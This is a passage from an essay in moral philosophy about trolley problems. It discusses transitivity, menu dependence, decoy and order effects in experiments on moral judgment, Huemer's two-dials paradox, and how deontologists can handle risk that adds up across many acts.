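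This account is therefore incompatible with the mother's three verdicts as they stand. The natural change is to say that she has more reason to save the five than to save her daughter but has a prerogative to put her daughter first. She may then save either her daughter or the five but, as with Roy, the prerogative would not permit her to kill the workman for her daughter's sake. This removes the cycle and requires only a modest revision, since many people will be content to say that a parent *may* save her own child.

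But when all three options are open, the option of doing nothing rules out saving her daughter, and the option of saving the five rules out doing nothing. Neither of the other options rules out saving the five, so the mother has to save them, which means killing the workman and letting her daughter die. Some people will think this is the right answer to a terrible case, and others will take it as a sign that her duty to her daughter was more than a prerogative.

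### Giving up transitivity, or distrusting the verdicts

Larry Temkin, in his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012), is willing to question transitivity. On the view he calls essentially comparative, an option's standing depends on what we compare it with, because different considerations are relevant to different comparisons. The option's own features, such as who lives, who dies and who does what, do not settle its standing. Muñoz distinguishes his prerogatives from this view, since their weight may still be fixed by how much each of the two options harms the agent.

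On an essentially comparative view, the mother's verdicts need no correction. The wrong of killing the workman is relevant when she compares saving her daughter with doing nothing, but not when she compares saving her daughter with saving the five. The three verdicts don't measure a single quantity, so there is no reason to expect them to form a consistent ranking. But if she keeps all three, she can't decide in the usual way, by rejecting any option that loses a comparison, because every option loses one. She needs some other account of what to do when all three options are available.

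The economist Tyler Cowen says that many comparisons have no right answer. He describes ranking as "a luxury, occasionally available", in a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. Applied to the two trolleys, this might mean that there is no right answer to whether the mother should save her daughter or the five. There would then be no cycle, because the cycle depends on that comparison. But we would also have to give up, in this case, one of the firmest convictions of ordinary morality, that a parent should save her own child.

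Hanson thinks the evidence could never justify giving up transitivity. Moral intuitions, he argues, are too noisy, varying with the culture, the person, the moment and the wording of the question. If people often misjudge pairs of options, their judgments will sometimes form cycles even when the truth is transitive. He compares this to sightings of alien spaceships. If one in a million people who look at clouds believe they see a spaceship, then even if one in a billion really do, we could not learn this from their reports, because the real sightings would be lost among the mistakes.

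A small calculation shows how often. Suppose that the true order of three options is X, Y, Z, and that a person gets each of the three pairs wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. She produces a cycle if she errs only on X and Z, or if she errs on both of the other pairs and gets that one right. The probability is

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

Someone with an error rate of 10 per cent will produce a cycle 9 per cent of the time, and someone with an error rate of 20 per cent will do so 16 per cent of the time. Hanson expects that if we asked random people to rank random options and estimate how likely they were to be mistaken, such errors would account for the cycles we found, but he cites no study in support. He also argues that since most of our intuitions are transitive, moral truth must be mostly transitive too, so error is the better explanation for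 any apparent exception.

This is a good reason to ignore a cycle in one person's judgments on one occasion. It is less persuasive about the mother's verdicts, because philosophers did not find them by random sampling, and each verdict rests on a principle that people can state and defend. Independent errors also tend to cancel out in a large group. If there were one true ranking and each person were more likely than not to get each pair right, the majority would be right about every pair, and its verdicts would form no cycle. If large majorities did endorse all three of the mother's verdicts, Hanson would need to blame a mistake that most people share, which random noise does not produce.

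If the mother accepts Hanson's argument in full, she can conclude that at least one of her three verdicts is wrong, but not which one. Until she finds some other reason to reject one of them, she knows no better than before which lever to pull.

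## How adding or removing an option changes the verdict

A mother might be right to put her daughter before five strangers when those are her only options, but wrong to do so when she could also leave both trolleys alone. The verdict would then be menu-dependent, because it changes when an option is added. Some menu-dependent verdicts are plainly correct. Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, mention a case from John Mikhail in which the bystander can also send the trolley down an empty side track. Most people accept turning the trolley onto one person in the ordinary Switch case, but doing so is wrong when the empty track is available.

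Menu dependence seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between A and B should not depend on the properties of an irrelevant third option. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, count it among the most fundamental principles of rational choice. A diner who orders chicken rather than fish, then switches to fish on hearing that there is also beef, violates this condition.

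Moral verdicts can concern either what is permissible or what is better, so the condition has two moral versions. Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, states them roughly as follows:

- **Permissibility:** if A is permissible when B and C are available, then A is permissible when B is the only alternative.
- **Ranking:** if A is better than B when C is available, then A is better than B when they are the only two options.

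Adding an empty track violates neither condition. Turning the trolley onto one person is permissible without the empty track and wrong with it, and the permissibility condition rules out only the opposite pattern. Killing the one can also remain better than letting five die, even though the empty track makes both wrong. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes on one fixed scale never needs more menu dependence than this, because a new option can replace the old best option but can't change how the existing options rank against each other.

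Asking whether a new option gives anyone a new complaint or removes an existing one helps to show whether the option supplies a real reason or only distracts. Adding an empty track, for example, allows the person on the side track to object that the bystander could have sent the trolley down the empty one.

### Thomson's third option

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), the article in which she changed her mind about the Switch case, Thomson put the bystander on a track of her own. If the bystander throws the switch to the right, the trolley kills a workman. If she throws it to the left, the trolley kills her. If she does nothing, five other workmen die. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs the argument in steps:

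1. She may not make the workman pay for a good deed when she could pay for it herself and is unwilling to.
2. Morality does not require her to give up her life, so she may let the five die.
3. Now remove the option of turning the trolley onto herself, which leaves the ordinary Switch case. If she would have refused to sacrifice herself, she cannot decently think herself entitled to sacrifice the workman.
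4. If she would have agreed to sacrifice herself, the workman still has not consented to die, and she has a permissible alternative, which is to do nothing.

Thomson concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley in either case. On her view, turning the trolley and pushing a man off a footbridge are both wrong, so there is no difference in permissibility to explain.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, objects to carrying a verdict over from a case with three options to a case with two. You may not kill a murderer if you can stop him by shooting him in the leg, but you may if killing him is the only way to stop the murder. Thomson could reply that you would take the option of shooting him in the leg, whereas the bystander may decline to sacrifice herself, and it is hard to see why losing an option she need not take should matter. Kamm answers that an option can affect what is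 permissible even if nobody takes it. When the bystander must choose between herself and the workman, she may have to treat his life as she treats her own. She has no such duty when she cannot sacrifice herself.

This seems right given the workman's possible complaints. With three options, he can complain that the bystander spared herself at his expense. In the ordinary Switch case, he can complain only that she would have done so if she had had the third option, which is a criticism of her character. A reader can therefore accept Thomson's verdict on the three-option case and still think that the bystander may turn the trolley in the ordinary one.

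Kamm goes further and rejects the verdict on the new case too. She distinguishes imposing a loss on someone from demanding that he volunteer for it. You may put a shield around the five, knowing that it will deflect the trolley onto somebody else, even if you would not do so if it would deflect the trolley onto you. You may also throw a life preserver to five drowning people instead of to one, although you would not give up your own to save them. Thomson's principle would forbid throwing the preserver to the five, which almost everyone accepts. In Kamm's view, impartiality instead requires the bystander to accept that another person may turn the trolley onto her, and that the workman may send it back if he can.

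Shaver objects to the third step. Suppose you would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. You can't decently think yourself entitled to blacken somebody else's toenail, yet if that would save the five, you must do it. Thomson could answer that everyone has a duty to give up a toenail for five lives, but not to die for them. But if the bystander may refuse to die because she may give her own life extra weight, that explains why she may spare herself and gives her no reason to spare the workman. Shaver also notes that the fourth step, if it worked, would make the third option unnecessary, because the workman's lack of consent was already part of the Switch case. Most people thought that the bystander could turn the trolley anyway.

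### A lesser harm to the same person

Kamm defends a different kind of menu dependence, which she calls secondary permissibility. On her view, an agent may harm someone in a way that would otherwise be wrong if this replaces a worse harm that she could permissibly have done to the same person. Suppose the bystander is about to turn the trolley onto a workman, killing him. She could instead push him into its path at a point where his body would stop it, which would leave him paralysed but alive. If pushing him were the only way to save the five, many deontologists would call it wrong because it uses him as a means. But if she will otherwise turn the trolley, pushing him saves his life, and he would presumably choose it.

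Pushing the workman is permissible only when the bystander could also turn the trolley, which breaks the permissibility condition. But the extra option is relevant, since it determines what will happen to the workman if she doesn't push him, and it removes his strongest complaint.

The same reasoning limits the principle. It doesn't allow her to push a different man, who would have been safe if she had turned the trolley. It also doesn't allow her to push the workman if she would never have turned the trolley, because he would then have been unharmed. Anyone who accepts Thomson's later view of the Switch case can't use the principle here, because on that view the bystander has no permissible killing to replace.

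### Saving one child when you could save two

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle called the all or nothing problem. In Tucker's version, two children are in a burning building. You could carry out one or both, and you would suffer the same severe burns either way. If you could reach only one child, it would be permissible to stay outside, though going in would be better. If you can reach both, you may still save neither, and you may save both, but it seems wrong to save just one. Adding the option to save both therefore seems to make saving only one wrong.

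Tucker explains this by giving reasons two kinds of weight. Justifying weight helps make an act permissible, and requiring weight helps make its alternatives wrong. An act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of every alternative. Avoiding severe burns has a great deal of justifying weight but no requiring weight, whereas saving a child's life has both.

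| Option | Justifying weight | Requiring weight | If you can reach one child | If you can reach both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 500 | 0 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Save one | 100 | 100 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Save both | 200 | 200 | Not available | Permissible |

Saving one child becomes wrong when you could save both, because its justifying weight of 100 is less than the 200 for saving both. This agrees with the children's complaints, since the second child can object that you left her behind when carrying her too would have required no further sacrifice from you.

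Many philosophers, including Muñoz, think that saving one child remains better than saving nobody even when saving only one is wrong. Tucker argues that saving nobody is better than saving one whenever you could save both. In his sense, calling an act better means recommending it, and nobody can follow advice that forbids an act and also recommends it over a permissible alternative. He therefore holds that permissible acts always rank above wrong ones, and that the extra good done by saving a child affects the ranking only between two permissible acts or two wrong ones. He accepts that this view violates the ranking condition, though it still satisfies the permissibility condition.

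The second child's complaint doesn't support the reversal. It is a reason not to leave her behind, but saving nobody also leaves her behind and lets the other child die. Suppose a rescuer refuses to save the second child out of hatred. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that if the rescuer won't save both, she ought at least to save one. Tucker replies that refusing to do what you ought to do doesn't change what you ought to do. All things considered, the rescuer still ought to save both, even though she isn't required to. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of the other two options is worse. Horton avoids the reversal by denying that a person willing to go into the building may stay outside, since such a person has no excuse for saving fewer than two.

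### Unger's extra options

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger added options to a trolley case to defend consequentialism. A trolley is about to kill six people, and a very heavy man on roller skates is standing on a path that crosses the track. You can start his skates by remote control and send him in front of the trolley, which will crush him and stop. Unger expected most people to reject this. He then added two more ways to save the six. You could turn the trolley onto three other people, or send a light trolley into its path carrying two heavy passengers, whose weight would help derail it. Unger predicted that people would now prefer sacrificing the skater to doing nothing, and thought this showed that their first reaction was mistaken.

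The extra options suggest a chain of comparisons: killing three people is better than letting six die, killing two is better than killing three, and killing one is better still. Someone who accepts the active-harm rule can reject the second comparison, because the three would die as a side effect, whereas the two passengers would die because their bodies help to stop the trolley. The new options don't change the skater's situation. Secondary permissibility can't justify sacrificing him, because his death would replace other people's deaths.

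Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, tested Unger's prediction in three online experiments. The first used Unger's wording. The other two described a train heading for nine workers. On the short menu, Carl could push a heavy worker off a bridge or do nothing. The long menu added four options, which would kill two, three, four and five people respectively. After exclusions, the experiments had 244, 261 and 169 participants. In the third, everyone judged both menus, and for each menu the table gives the answers of those who saw it first.

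| Experiment | Options | Sacrifice the heavy man | Do nothing | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | 83% | 17% | – |
| 1 | Four | 75% | 8% | 18% |
| 2 | Two | 56% | 44% | – |
| 2 | Six | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | Two | 29% | 71% | – |
| 3 | Six | 71% | 14% | 14% |

Some of these figures are surprisingly high even with two options. Earlier studies of the Footbridge case found that 11 to 18 per cent of people thought pushing was permissible, according to the blog Dance of Reason (2015).

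To measure the effect of the extra options, Wiegmann and Meyer excluded everyone who chose an intermediate option. Among the rest, 75 per cent preferred pushing to doing nothing in the second experiment's long menu, against 56 per cent in the short one. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that anyone's verdict depended on the menu. For example, a man who would turn the train onto five workers to save nine but would never push anybody does nothing on the short menu and uses the switch on the long one. His ranking of the options is the same in both, but excluding him from the long menu's results raises the share of pushers among those who remain. The proportion of all participants who chose to push was slightly lower with the long menu.

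The third experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the share who chose to push rose from 29 per cent with two options to 71 per cent with six. If everyone had a fixed ranking, extra options could only draw people away from pushing. However, participants with two options said yes or no to whether Carl should push the man, while those with six picked an option. On the yes-or-no question alone, which gives the clearest comparison, 74 per cent of those who had already judged the six options said that Carl should push, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not. Since the extra options were no longer available to Carl, they couldn't have given him a reason to push. Wiegmann and Meyer suggest that seeing several options with different death tolls leads people to focus on the numbers. People may also expect the right answer to be among the many ways of intervening rather than the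 one way of doing nothing.

### When an added option makes pushing look worse

An extra option can also have the opposite effect. Shallow and colleagues asked 168 students to approve or disapprove of each available act when a trolley was heading for five people. Some students could only push one person or do nothing, while others could also turn the trolley onto a side track with two or four people on it.

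| Menu | Approve pushing one | Approve switching | Approve doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 26% | – | 58% |
| Switch onto two or do nothing | – | 79% | 43% |
| Switch onto four or do nothing | – | 68% | 63% |
| All three, switch kills two | 12% | 23% | 74% |
| All three, switch kills four | 38% | 38% | 33% |

Approval of turning the trolley onto two people fell from 79 to 23 per cent when pushing one person was also possible. Only 12 per cent of the students approved of pushing when both options were available. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong has no reason to reject using the switch just because pushing is possible, even though the two people on the side track might seem to have a new complaint, that the bystander could have killed one person instead.

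Approval of doing nothing was 74 per cent when the switch would kill two people and 33 per cent when it would kill four. If people were responding to a real moral reason, approval should have been lower when the switch killed two, because letting five die is harder to justify when fewer people would die instead. Shallow and colleagues explain the pattern by a similarity effect known from studies of shoppers, in which a new product draws shoppers away from the product it most resembles. On this account, switching onto four people draws approval away from doing nothing because it resembles letting five die, whereas switching onto two resembles pushing one. Only 21 students saw the menu on which the switch kills four, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

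### Options that nobody has reason to choose

Adding an inferior version of option A can make people more likely to choose A over B. Psychologists call this an attraction effect, and the inferior version a decoy. Hao and Lewis looked for this effect using a question about rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B a 30 per cent chance of saving 33, so each would save about 10 people on average. In one version of the question, the decoy was a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people, which is worse than A. In the other, it was a 25 per cent chance of saving 33, which is worse than B.

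The 51 students in the analysis usually gave the same answer to both versions. When they switched between A and B, they mostly switched towards whichever plan was clearly better than the decoy. They did so in 84 per cent of switches when the decoy was worse in one respect, and in 76 per cent when it was worse in both.

The effect was less regular in other moral choices. Hao and Lewis gave 475 people dilemmas such as which prisoner to release from a crowded jail and whether to pay more for a laptop from a company that treats its workers well. When the decoy was worse in one respect, 22 per cent of pairs of answers switched towards the option it was meant to favour, and 15 per cent switched the other way. When it was worse in both respects, 23 per cent switched each way. In a further experiment with 456 people and revised dilemmas, about 10 per cent of pairs switched in the expected direction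 and about 5 per cent in the opposite one. Explaining to participants that some options would be plainly worse than others made no difference.

When a planner adds a worse rescue plan that she will not use, no one gains or loses a complaint, so this decoy gives her no moral reason to change her choice. Hao and Lewis still don't call the reversals irrational. Someone who can only roughly estimate the value of each plan may do well to take easy comparisons into account, such as the one between a plan and a clearly worse alternative. This defends the habit as a way of coping with uncertainty, but it doesn't justify a planner who has worked out that A and B are equally good and still chooses between them because of the decoy.

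Training in moral philosophy doesn't seem to remove the influence of extra options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer reported in a later study that irrelevant options affect expert philosophers too. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann then tested philosophers and laypeople on five ways of influencing a judgment, one of which was a decoy. Together, the five had a significant effect on both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. The evidence about the decoy itself is weak because its effect reached significance in each group only on a lenient one-sided test, and Wiegmann confirmed that he and Horvath had not corrected for testing several effects at once.

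## When two acts are judged differently one by one and together

Adding another act can change a moral verdict, just as adding another option can. In the paradox of the two dials, Huemer describes two acts that each seem wrong on their own but seem right together. He also describes the reverse problem, in which each act in a series seems permissible but the whole series does not.

### The two dials

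Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she can reach two dials that are each connected to both machines. The left dial increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The right dial increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. Mary turns the left dial and then immediately the right one.

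| What Mary does | Change in A's pain | Change in B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the left dial | +1 | −2 |
| Turns the right dial | −2 | +1 |
| Turns both | −1 | −1 |

Turning the left dial hurts A, who has done nothing to deserve it and hasn't agreed to it. It also uses him as a means, because Huemer stipulates that B gets relief only if somebody strapped to A's machine receives the extra current. Anyone who thinks a doctor may not kill one patient for organs that would save five should object to this too. Once Mary has turned the left dial, the same objection applies to turning the right one, with B as the victim. Yet it is hard to object to her turning both, since together they reduce each prisoner's pain by one, and she ought to have turned a single dial that did the same.

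The argument relies on two principles that say nothing about which acts are right:

- **Individuation independence:** whether behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether it counts as one action or several.
- **Two wrongs don't make a right:** if one act is wrong, and another is wrong given that the agent does the first, then it is wrong to do both.

Huemer compares individuation independence to Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who thought that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, a musket ball and a cannonball tied together should fall faster than the cannonball alone if they count as one object, but slower if they count as two, because the lighter ball would slow the heavier one. How we count objects can't affect how fast they fall, and Huemer thinks that how we count actions can't affect whether they are wrong.

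The words "given that" in the other principle allow for cases like defusing a bomb by cutting two wires at once. Cutting either wire alone would set off the bomb, but given that you are cutting one, you should cut the other. The full argument has six steps:

1. If one act is wrong, and another is wrong given that the agent does the first, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If deontology is true, it is wrong for Mary to turn the left dial.
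3. If deontology is true, it is wrong for her to turn the right dial given that she turns the left.
4. So if deontology is true, it is wrong for her to turn both.
5. But it is not wrong for her to turn both.
6. So deontology is false.

"Deontology" here means only the minimal commitment that Huemer ascribes to deontologists, so the harm need not be torture. *The Biggest Problem with Deontology* gives an example with two computer programs. One steals $1 from A and gives B $2, and the other steals $1 from B and gives A $2. Running both leaves each person $1 better off.

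Huemer thinks consequentialism is the only natural way to resolve the conflict. A consequentialist approves of each turn because each reduces the total pain by one. Huemer admits that most people will find this uncomfortable, since by the same reasoning the doctor may take the organs. According to *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, Huemer is a deontologist and has no good solution.

### Two switches and six broken ribs

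In a trolley version of the paradox, two trolleys are rolling towards Ann and Ben, who are trapped on separate tracks. Each trolley will break three of its victim's ribs. A bystander can pull two switches. The left switch tightens a cable around Ann's chest, which breaks one more of her ribs but slows Ben's trolley enough to save two of his ribs. The right switch does the same with Ann and Ben reversed.

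| Switches pulled | Ann's broken ribs | Ben's broken ribs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Left only | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Right only | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Nobody dies, so the numbers rule doesn't apply. The active-harm rule counts heavily against each pull, because the cable works only if someone's body holds it in place. If the bystander considers one pull at a time and refuses both, Ann and Ben each end up with an extra broken rib.

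If there were no cables and each switch merely diverted a danger from one person to the other, most people would accept each pull, as they do in the Switch case. The paradox would then arise only for those who accept Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

### Consent, net harm and compensation

One reply is that each prisoner would consent to being hurt on condition that Mary turns the other dial too, so each turn would be permissible as long as she turns both. But A might be so indignant at being tortured at all that he consents only to the right dial, which is best for him. Huemer doesn't think this is irrational. If a mugger is going to either punch you or shoot you, you would rather he punched you, but you don't consent to the punch. If B is equally stubborn, Mary is not permitted to turn either dial, even though both prisoners would rather she turned both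 than neither.

The economist Bryan Caplan compared such a prisoner to someone who foolishly refuses a vaccination but whom we still have no right to vaccinate by force. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, replied that nobody needs a victim's consent to stop torturing him. His reply is plausible, but it applies to Mary's case only if we treat the two turns together as a reduction in torture, because each turn by itself also increases somebody's pain.

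Someone might instead deny that turning the right dial harms B on balance, since he still ends up in less pain than he began with. Huemer answers with a case in which a sadist, Jane, finds a victim whose pain is steadily falling because the torture machine is breaking down. She turns up the current to slow the fall. The victim's pain still decreases, but Jane has plainly harmed him, because he would have been in less pain without her.

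A thief who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to repay the first. This counts against another defence Mary might give, that the right dial compensates A for what she did to him with the left. Thomson described a doctor who poisons five patients, repents, and can now save them only by taking a healthy patient's organs. Most people think he still may not take them, even though he will otherwise have murdered five people.

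B's position differs from the healthy patient's because B gained from the harm to A, while the patient gained nothing from the poisoning. Huemer replies that doing B a favour wouldn't entitle Mary to punch him on the nose, even if the favour helped him more than the punch hurt him.

### Judging the plan as a whole

A deontologist could make an exception for any act that belongs to a set of acts that together benefit everyone concerned. Each act in the set would have to be necessary for the overall benefit, or the exception would allow a rescuer to save a man's life and then beat him up. Huemer calls this exception ad hoc and gives several cases against it. In one, another guard has injured A, so that the prisoners are in exactly as much pain as they would be if Mary had just turned the left dial. Only the right dial is available, and a deontologist will say that she may not turn it. In a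 variation, Mary has lost her memory and doesn't know whether she or the guard caused A's extra pain. Huemer finds it very implausible that she must learn which of them did before she can know whether to turn the dial.

In another case, Mary turns only the left dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in a different prison, she happens to find the same two prisoners attached to the same kind of machines, and she turns only the right dial. Both acts seem wrong to a deontologist. Huemer thinks shortening the gap to one second should make no difference.

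A deontologist can answer the ten-year case by applying the active-harm rule to plans. In that case, Mary had no plan to turn both dials. She hurt A for B's sake, and years later she hurt B for A's. When she sets out to turn both dials, she has a single plan that leaves nobody worse off, however long the gap between the turns. A deontologist who gives this answer can accept both of Huemer's principles but must reject steps 2 and 3 of his argument, because neither turn is wrong when it is part of the plan.

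There is another reason for this answer besides escaping the paradox. Mary had no right to hurt A for B's benefit unless she was going to turn the other dial as well, so B can't accept the relief and then demand that she leave the other dial alone. He could still object to a punch on the nose, because his relief didn't depend on it.

The memory case is more difficult. If plans are what matter, Mary needs to know whether she is halfway through one, although A and B are in the same pain either way. A similar difficulty arises if she turns the left dial out of favouritism and regrets it a second later. Judging by plans seems to forbid her from turning the right dial, because she never planned to turn both, yet turning it would have been right if she had intended to do so a moment earlier. Some deontologists will accept this, since they think that intentions can make an act wrong, but leaving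 the right dial alone leaves A in the most pain for a reason that has nothing to do with him.

If the active-harm rule applies to plans, it still forbids pushing a man off a footbridge to save five, because no part of that plan benefits him. But an agent then cannot tell whether an act is permissible without knowing what else she will do. She might also harm someone now, expecting to make up for it later, and then fail to.

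Deontologists seem to have written little in direct response to the paradox, and the University of Colorado's record of Huemer's paper shows only four citations. Deontologists have written more about the reverse problem.

### Permitted risks that add up

Some deontologists give a prohibition absolute priority, so that no benefit, however large, can justify violating it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a prohibition applies when the agent doesn't know whether she would violate it. Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident. You can't be sure whether either skier is acting deliberately.

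A natural answer is to allow a shot when the risk of killing an innocent skier is low enough. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the risk is 9 per cent for each skier, independently. You may then shoot either one alone, but if you shoot both, the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, which is over the limit.

The problem grows with the number of acts. Suppose a bystander can often save five people from a trolley by pushing a figure off a footbridge. Each time, the figure is almost certainly a weighted dummy, but there is a 0.9 per cent chance it is a man. Her rule permits a risk of killing an innocent person if it is below 1 per cent. Over *n* independent pushes, the chance that she kills at least one man is 1 − 0.991ⁿ.

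| Pushes | Chance of killing at least one man | People saved from trolleys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 10 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 50 |
| 100 | 59.5% | 500 |
| 500 | 98.9% | 2,500 |

Each push is within her limit, but two together exceed it, and after a hundred she has probably killed somebody. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that allowing each push but forbidding both violates another plausible principle, that two rights don't make a wrong. Under this principle, an agent may do both of two acts if each is permissible whether or not she does the other.

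### Banning all risk, or limiting the total

She could avoid the problem by refusing to run any risk of killing an innocent person. She would then never push a dummy, however many people were on the track. Under the same rule, courts could never punish anyone, because no verdict is completely certain. An absolute duty to keep promises, applied this way, would rule out every action, since anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten. If the prohibition instead applied only when the agent was certain that she would violate it, it would almost never apply, because people are almost never completely certain of anything.

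She could instead apply the 1 per cent limit to everything she does in her life. Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in roughly this way. Such a limit is not contradictory. Kirkpatrick (2017) points out in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* that being permitted to do each of several things is different from being permitted to do all of them. If you have promised to eat only one of two cakes, you may eat either, but not both.

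A lifetime limit allows too little. The bystander could push one dummy and would then have to let every later group of five die. Huemer applies the limit to criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts only when the defendant has a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent. Its total risk of punishing an innocent person still passes 1 per cent after about a thousand convictions, and after a million it is nearly certain to have punished one. If each juror has a separate limit, two jurors at the same trial may need different standards of proof because one has convicted people before. If everybody shares one limit, earlier juries may have used it up.

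Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed limiting the risk to each individual instead. If a different man would be at risk each time, the bystander could then push a hundred dummies, because no man would face more than a 0.9 per cent risk. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, the rule permits only the attack on the city.

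### Judging each act alone, or in a bundle

Tarsney thinks that someone who believes in absolute prohibitions should judge each choice by itself and derive the verdict on a series of choices from those judgments. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each one. You may also hit both with a single bullet if you could have shot either one separately, because you have then made two choices. But if a single bullet through both skiers is the only way to stop them, you face one choice with a 17 per cent risk, which is forbidden. So whether you may fire the single bullet depends on whether you could have fired two instead. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse.

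To show why, Tarsney imagines an agent who takes a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten, and does so a thousand times with different people. She will almost certainly kill somebody. If she may do this over a lifetime, it is hard to see why she may not take all the risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or one button that does the same thing. Tarsney then moves by small steps to a case in which she kills ten people, whose names she knows, to save 10,000. Someone who believes in absolute prohibitions has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney would reject the one from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

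Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even when each act in it is permissible, and he considers this an advantage of deontology. In his example, you may take your dog to the office although an unknown colleague has a severe allergy, because she would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with you and the dog. If you become the lift operator, each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is a serious risk. Committing yourself to the series of rides is a further act, which can be wrong even if no single ride is.

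Tenenbaum doesn't conclude that the total risk always decides the matter. Firing six guns at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one loaded gun. But setting up a court system is a different kind of act from knowingly punishing an innocent person, even though the system will almost certainly punish some innocent people. It isn't obvious which of these a hundred pushes resemble, but they look more like the six guns if the bystander simply keeps pushing, and more like the courts if she runs a rescue service with rules about when to push.

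### Weighing risks

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the reason against killing someone has a finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of killing someone has weight *p* × *W* against the act. Suppose the bystander thinks that killing one person as a means is as bad as letting 500 die. A 0.9 per cent risk then counts as much as 4.5 deaths, so she may push the figure to save five people. A hundred such pushes carry risks that count as much as 450 deaths, and they save 500 people. She gets the same verdict whether she judges the pushes singly or together, because the weight of the risks and the number of people saved grow at the same rate. If she can see that the figure is a man, it is still wrong for her to push him to save five.

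But she may push him to save 501, which nobody who believes in an absolute prohibition can accept. Tenenbaum also doubts that deontologists have any reason to multiply. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, it doesn't follow that a one-in-ten chance of telling a lie shows a tenth as much disrespect. Consequentialists multiply because they aim to bring about as much value as possible, but the deontologists he defends don't have that aim.

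Weighing risks doesn't solve the paradox of the dials either, because Mary knows exactly what each dial will do. If harming A counts for much more than an equal benefit to B, each turn is still wrong by itself. To solve the paradox, she would have to judge her plans as wholes as well as weigh risks. A large enough benefit would then override her prohibition on harm, and she couldn't apply the prohibition to either dial without first deciding what to do with the other.

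## How the order in which cases are judged changes the verdicts

In experiments, people's verdicts on a trolley case often change if they have just judged another one. The earlier case should make no difference because, unlike an extra option or an extra act, it is separate from the situation the bystander is in. It involves a different trolley and different people, and nothing she decided there affects anyone in the case she is judging now.

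### Switch first or Footbridge first

To test for an order effect, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group judges the Switch case and then the Footbridge case, and the other judges them in the opposite order. If the order makes no difference, the two groups' average verdicts on each case should be about the same.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello ran this experiment in 2008. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, give the percentages who found each act acceptable:

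| Case | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 94% | 78% |
| Footbridge | 46% | 48% |

Approval of turning the trolley fell by 16 points among people who had just judged the push, while approval of pushing hardly changed. Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they reanalysed a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, in which people rated acts from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two cases in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person. Ratings of the two medical cases were almost the same in both orders. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that far fewer of his students would turn the trolley if he had first asked them about killing a man for his organs.

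Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that the effect would be stronger if each case closely resembled the one before it. They wrote five cases in which a railway employee called Karl can save three workers from a runaway train, but only by causing one other person's death. The series runs from pushing someone off a bridge to redirecting the train with a switch, and the three cases in between, labelled Trap, Redirect and Run Over, introduce the differences gradually. Fifty people judged the whole series, half in each direction, and 100 students in a pilot study judged one case each. The table gives the percentage who disagreed with what Karl would do.

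| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

Among the people who started with the push, most rejected each of the five acts, including three that most people in the other group accepted. Twenty of them rejected the push, and only three of those 20 had changed to approval by the end. In the group that started with the switch, 17 people approved of it, and 11 of those had withdrawn their approval by the time they reached the push. With only 25 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference on the Switch case is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

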